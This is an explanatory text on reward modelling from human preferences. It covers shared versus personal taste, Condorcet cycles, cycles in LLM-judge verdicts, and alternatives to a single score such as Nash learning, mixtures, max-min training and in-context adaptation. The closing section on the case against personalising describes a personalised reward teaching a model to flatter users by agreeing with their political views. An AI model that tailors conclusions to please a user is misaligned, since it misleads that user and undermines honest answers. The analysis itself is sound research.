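A model's failure to learn personal taste is stronger evidence of shared taste when each rater supplies more data. Suppose a rater picks the longer answer 60 percent of the time, while raters as a whole split evenly. After 15 comparisons, a model that infers this rater's leaning from the majority of their choices will be right 79 percent of the time. Its predictions of the rater's choices will then be right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a model given the true leaning, so it loses about four of the ten percentage points it could gain over a coin toss. The model would also have to learn that length mattered. The missing gain on PRISM is therefore weak evidence about whether its participants had different tastes.

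The result for Community Alignment is harder to dismiss. Training used about 135 pairs from a typical rater. If each choice among four answers supplied three of those pairs, that is about 45 choices. For raters who favor one side 60 percent of the time, 45 choices are enough to tell which side they favor in about nine cases out of ten. If many of these 200 people had simple leanings of that strength, on qualities the embeddings represented, personal rewards should have helped. They didn't, which is some evidence that this group largely shares a ranking on those qualities. The test could still have missed tastes that change with the topic.

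*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models built to predict each person's own judgment of a text. The models did better for people who agreed more with others, and more labels from a person brought no statistically significant improvement. The models may mostly learn what people have in common, though they are meant to capture differences. People with unusual views might have stable tastes that the models miss, or they might be less consistent. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't separate these explanations.

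Successful predictions for new people are more direct evidence of shared preferences. In the test with 60 new raters, the shared score beat Skywork's original score by 0.029, nearly the same as its advantage for raters in the training data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found something similar for personalised answers. A model with 12 features, trained on some participants' preferences, predicted 72.8 percent of other participants' strong preferences, compared with 59.6 percent for a language model acting as judge. People can evidently share standards, such as a dislike of unwarranted personal assumptions, even when each is judging an answer about their own life.

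These results show that raters have a good deal in common, but not how much they differ beyond that. Community Alignment already contains thousands of prompts that at least ten people judged. If some of those people judged the same answers again, researchers could measure lasting disagreement without predicting anyone's taste from the text.

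## When no single order exists, and what can replace one score

Raters can disagree permanently and still produce a majority order. In the earlier example, two camps have opposite rankings, but the majority preferences still give the order a, b, c. Other patterns of disagreement produce no order because the majority preferences contradict each other.

### The Condorcet cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in 1785. Suppose raters fall into three equal groups and nobody makes mistakes.

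| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | a | b | c |
| Group 2 | b | c | a |
| Group 3 | c | a | b |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer a to b, groups 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and groups 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each majority is two thirds, and together they form a Condorcet cycle.

Every answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have an average win rate of one half. If raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, which gives a log-loss of 0.693, the same as random guessing. A model that could represent the three majorities would have a log-loss of 0.637. Training on equal scores also doesn't favour any of the three answers, so raters with firm preferences have the same effect as raters who don't care.

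Cycles are harder to notice when the groups differ in size. If the groups make up 40, 35 and 25 percent of raters, then 65 percent of raters prefer a to b, 75 percent prefer b to c, and 60 percent prefer c to a. The average win rates are 52.5 percent for a, 55 for b and 42.5 for c. The reward model now ranks b first, a second and c third, although 65 percent of raters prefer a to b.

No other way of fitting scores would solve this. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Agreement here requires only that the majority's choice has the higher score, by any margin.

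A cycle rules out such scores. If there are finitely many answers and no cycles, such scores exist. Moving repeatedly from an answer to one that beats it must end at an answer that nothing beats. That answer gets the highest score, and repeating the process on the remaining answers gives the rest of the scores in descending order. It is also enough to check answers three at a time. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle, and if a beats c, then a, c and d do.

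### Disagreement that keeps an order

The economist Duncan Black described in 1948 a kind of disagreement that never produces cycles. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Length is a natural example. These shares are invented:

| Order of preference | Share of raters |
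|---|---|
| Short, medium, long | 35% |
| Medium, short, long | 10% |
| Medium, long, short | 15% |
| Long, medium, short | 40% |

Medium is preferred to short by 65 percent of raters and to long by 60 percent, while 55 percent prefer long to short. The majority order is therefore medium, long, short, although only 15 percent of raters hold that order.

Black's argument works for any odd number of raters. If we line them up from shortest to longest favourite length, the middle rater and everyone before them form a majority, and they all prefer the middle rater's favourite to anything longer. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers it to anything shorter, so it beats every other option. Preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so repeating the argument gives the rest of the order.

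Condorcet's three groups don't fit on any such line. Whichever answer goes in the middle, one group ranks it last, and people with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle answer last.

Single-peaked preferences are compatible with a single order even though they are purely personal taste. The age preferences that Hitsch and colleagues estimated for daters have this shape, with a peak at each man's ideal age. Preferences over AI answers are plausibly single-peaked for one quality at a time. They may not be when answers differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, or when people want either a one-line reply or a full explanation and nothing in between.

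### Cycles within one person

One rater can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate of two answers if their accuracy differs by more than 5 points, and the shorter one otherwise.

| | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 300 words |
| b | 85 | 200 words |
| c | 80 | 100 words |

The rater picks b over a and c over b because the one picked is shorter each time, but picks a over c because a is much more accurate. The cycle arises because the deciding quality changes from one pair to the next. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this kind in 1969. A rater who judged by a fixed weighted sum of accuracy and brevity would never produce a cycle.

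A person can also reproduce Condorcet's example alone, by ranking three answers on three criteria and preferring whichever answer in a pair wins on most of them. If the order is a, b, c for accuracy, b, c, a for brevity and c, a, b for tone, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each on two of the three criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles among language models ranked on measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. It found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects on a standard knowledge test. This doesn't show that cycles are frequent, because the search covered every set of three measures from a list of six, and a subject counted if any set produced a single cycle.

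Random error produces cycles too. A rater who tosses a coin for each of three pairs gets a cycle a quarter of the time. If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance is 13 percent, and with scores of 6, 3 and 0 it is 0.4 percent. To tell whether a cycle in pooled data comes from groups, individuals or error, researchers need the same people to judge all three pairs, preferably more than once.

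### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu, Long and colleagues drew random mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6 percent of the mixes had a cycle. The risk grows with the number of answers because there are more sets of three that could form a cycle, and 10 answers contain 120 such sets. If at least three raters each hold a random ranking, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

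Liu, Long and colleagues extend this to raters who tend to prefer some answers to others. Each answer has a weight, and a rater picks a first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The rater then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. Cycles still become almost certain if the weights stay within fixed limits.

This theorem is weaker evidence against reward models than it may seem. Its rankings are the same as those in the earlier taste model with independent Gumbel tastes. The pooled choices of a large population with such tastes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they contain no cycles if the weights differ. Cycles appear in the theorem because a fixed number of raters judge more and more answers, many of them nearly equal in weight. Small panels are realistic, but the theorem doesn't imply that the wider public's preferences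 are cyclic.

### Cycles among human raters and AI judges

Human votes depart slightly from any single score. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes. Xing converted each pair's win rate into a score gap and found the scores that best fit all the gaps. These scores left 4.2 percent of the sum of squared gaps unexplained. In votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, chance alone left an average of 2.5 percent unexplained, and fewer than one simulation in a hundred reached 4.2 percent.

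The best set of scores loses very little information, about 0.0013 bits per vote after a rough correction for chance, compared with the one bit carried by the outcome of a coin toss. No individual cycle stood out, and the loss beyond chance was no longer statistically significant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

A remainder of this kind can arise without a Condorcet cycle. The two raters with utility gaps of 3 and 0.2 shared a ranking, yet no scores could match their combined choices. The votes also compare whole language models, and one may be better at code and another at poetry, so the remainder could come from combining votes on different prompts.

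*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five people rate four AI-generated designs for each prompt, proposes using cycles to detect factions. A weak shared order with random error should produce fewer cycles than random rankings, and factions with unrelated preferences should produce more. But the test could miss important disagreement, because two camps with exactly opposite rankings never produce a cycle.

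For individual answers, the available cycle rates come mainly from language models acting as judges and may not apply to people. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o's judgments formed cycles in 4.7 percent of tests, Llama-4's in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 percent. Random choices would have formed cycles in at least 25 percent.

Some of these cycles are side effects of how the judge works. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a major cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Showing each pair in both orders reduced the problem. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested judges on summaries of 30 documents. The median document had no cycles, and a few documents accounted for most of the cycles, typically ones whose summaries differed only subtly.

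Pooling questions can create cycles even when the judge is consistent on each one. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) made 3,600 small datasets, each with one AI judge, seven language models of similar ability and five questions. They found cycles in 34.7 percent of the datasets. The judge scored each answer separately, so its verdicts on a single question could not form a cycle. But each question had its own ranking of the seven models, as each of Condorcet's groups did. Most of the cycles were weak. When Liu, Chen and Yan kept only the strongest pattern in each dataset, 103 of the 1,249 datasets with cycles still had one.

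Developers can treat cycles as faults in the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes correcting labels that form cycles, or giving them less weight, and then fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This makes sense if the cycles come from error or bias, but it would hide a cycle that came from three groups with firm but different preferences.

### Learning pairwise preferences directly

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the single score, and they address different failures.

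| Method | What it needs beyond pooled comparisons | What it is meant to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | Nothing | Cycles |
| Mixture of reward functions | Information about the user or request | Differences between groups |
| Max-min training | Groups, known or inferred | Neglect of the worst-served group |
| In-context adaptation | A few choices from each new person | Personal taste |

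Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, drops the assumption that each answer has a score. A neural network takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how often raters would prefer the first. Training then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its most successful rival π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P is the chance that raters prefer an answer from π to one from π′. The best policy wins at least half the time against every rival.

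With the three groups of 40, 35 and 25 percent, this policy gives answer a 50 percent of the time, b 20 percent and c 30 percent. A rival that always gave a would win 65 percent of comparisons with b, 40 percent with c and half with a, so it would win 50 percent overall. So would a rival that always gave b or c. A policy that always gave b, the answer with the highest fitted score, would lose 65 percent of comparisons with a. Halpern and colleagues point out that, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the result is the same as that of a voting rule called the maximal lottery.

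The policy varies its answers at random, without matching them to people. With three equal groups, it gives everyone their favourite, second and last choice each a third of the time. If one answer beats every other by majority, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the policy always gives that answer, even if the other answers form a cycle. In the example of two camps, the policy would always give a, so 30 percent of raters would always get their last choice. Nash learning therefore handles cycles but doesn't protect minorities, which is consistent with the harm to subgroups in the coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues.

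Direct comparison is also expensive. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 120. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, avoid this by giving each answer both a score r and a short list of numbers v. The predicted gap between answers i and j is

r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

where W is a matrix chosen so that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the last term. For Condorcet's example, the scores can be equal and the three lists can be points on a circle, 120 degrees apart. The last term is then proportional to the sine of the angle from one point to the next, so each answer beats the next one round the circle by the same amount.

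The practical benefit appears small so far. The extra term improved a small model's result on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23 percent. Huang and colleagues used artificial data to test cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which introduced the cyclic part of this design, also constructed its cycles by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness in existing ratings. These tests show that the models can represent cycles, but not that ignoring cycles makes real systems much worse.

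### Mixtures of reward functions

A mixture model gives each group its own reward function. In MiCRo, Shen and colleagues start from an existing reward model and add several small scoring layers, one for each presumed group. A further network, the router, reads the prompt and decides how much weight w each layer gets. The predicted chance that raters choose y⁺ over y⁻ is

Σ wₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻))

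where the sum runs over the groups k. This is an average of probabilities instead of an average of scores, so three layers could reproduce Condorcet's cycle exactly.

The first stage of training uses ordinary pooled comparisons. In the second, the router learns to use context, such as an instruction that the user wants a rigorous answer. Shen and colleagues used 50 examples with context for each criterion. On the RPR dataset, whose criteria include clarity, humour and scientific rigour, accuracy was 82 percent, compared with 66 percent for a single reward. On HelpSteer2 it was 78 percent, compared with 76.

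The groups in these tests were rating criteria, not people. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings on each criterion into separate comparisons and dropped any pair on which all the criteria agreed from the training data. This made disagreement much more common than in ordinary data. When they instead trained on a large general collection of comparisons and tested on RPR, the gain over a single reward was only about one percentage point.

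The main objection is that the layers may not correspond to real groups, because many different populations could produce the same pooled choices between two answers. A layer can also learn a preference for harmful answers. Shen and colleagues recommend testing each layer on safety data and switching off any that scores rejected answers unusually highly.

Even a correct mixture doesn't determine how much weight each group should get. If the system has no information about the person asking, it must again combine the groups' rewards into one score, though that score can reflect how strongly each group feels. The mixture also doesn't capture differences between people in the same group.

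### Training for the worst-served group

Max-min training uses separate rewards to train one policy for everybody. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts the data into groups, fits a reward function for each and then trains the policy to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible:

max over π of min over groups k of the average of rₖ(x, y)

Max-min training protects minorities from answers like the offensive one in the earlier example, which was worth 1 to the majority and −10 to the minority. The alternative was worth 0.5 to everyone, so the method chooses it. Cycles aren't a problem either, because the method compares rewards rather than majorities.

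But the result depends on whether a constant is added to one group's rewards, which choices can't reveal. This is why Proposition 3.1 of Shirali and colleagues rules the method out. For example, adding 20 to both of the minority's rewards changes none of its choices. The offensive answer is then worth 1 to the majority and 10 to the minority, and the alternative is worth 0.5 and 20.5. The lowest reward is now 1 for the offensive answer and 0.5 for the alternative, so max-min training picks the offensive answer.

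A developer could remove this ambiguity by measuring each group's gain over what the reference model already gives it. But the result would then depend on the reference model, and the benefits a group already gets from that model would not count. The developer also has to decide what counts as a group. A very small group with extreme preferences can determine the policy for everyone, and dividing people differently can change which group is worst off. Members with unusual tastes get no protection within their group.

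### Adapting to a new person from a few examples

In-context adaptation is a way to model individual taste. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on comparisons from many people. The model can then predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones, with no need to retrain it or assign the person to a group.

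Sun and colleagues prove that a simple version of this model fails for some new people, however many choices they supply. The model codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference between the two answers' features, and averages the results. It then applies a fixed linear formula to this average to estimate the person's tastes. This fails because the average levels off as tastes get stronger. If two answers always differ by one unit of a feature, a person who gives the feature a weight of 1 has an average of 0.46, and a person who gives it a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96. A formula that is right for the first person would estimate the second person's weight as 2.1 instead of 4.

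The proof applies to a one-layer model with a linear formula. Under the Bradley–Terry model, enough varied choices from one person determine that person's weights, so a more flexible model could in principle recover them. In a simulation, though, a version based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was 93 percent accurate for people like those in its training data but only 69 percent accurate for people with different tastes.

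The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decisions, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and a stronger preference reaches it sooner. The reward gap is then

gap = ½ · (average choice) / (average response time)

so the ratio keeps growing when the average choice has levelled off. With response times, the GPT-2 version reached 88 percent for people with different tastes.

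In the test with real people, 42 participants chose between pairs of options, each of which would give them one of two foods at random. With 16 examples from new people, accuracy was 70.5 percent using response times and 63.1 percent without them. Response times may be harder to interpret when people choose between AI answers, because a long answer takes longer to read whatever they think of it. People also differ in how well they tell options apart. Xing analysed an experiment in which participants judged the angles of bars. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the options were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most, but some participants' choices were six times as sensitive to a given difference as others'.

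If it works, this method serves people whose tastes match no existing group. It still gives each person one score per answer, so it can't represent a person whose own preferences are cyclic. It also requires that a few choices can reveal a person's tastes, and Eldagla and colleagues found no sign of such tastes on Community Alignment.

### The case against personalising

A system that learns what one person prefers may learn to flatter them. Suppose a user compares pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user's political views, and picks the agreeing answer 80 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to that user adds 1.4 for agreement. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives the agreeing answer 80 percent of the time when β is 1 and 94 percent of the time when β is 0.5. A shared reward can also encourage flattery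 if enough raters like it. But when raters hold opposing views, their preferences for particular conclusions partly cancel out in a shared reward, which can't happen in a reward fitted to one person.

Personal rewards can also vary standards that should be the same for everyone. Two users who ask whether a medicine is safe with alcohol should get the same facts, even if one prefers reassuring answers. A developer could keep a shared score for accuracy and safety and personalise only length, tone and format. Somebody would still have to decide which qualities users may change, and these can't always be separated from the shared ones. A shorter answer, for example, may leave out a warning.

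Privacy is also a concern, because a record of someone's choices can reveal their religion, politics or health, especially if the prompts concern their own life. Methods that use response times need to monitor behaviour as well. In-context adaptation has the same problem even though it leaves the model unchanged, because the system must still keep the person's earlier choices or ask for them again.

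Shirali and colleagues warn that a separate reward model for each person would require a lot of training and storage. Low-rank rewards reduce this to a few weights per person, and in-context adaptation requires no new training, but both still need comparisons from every user.
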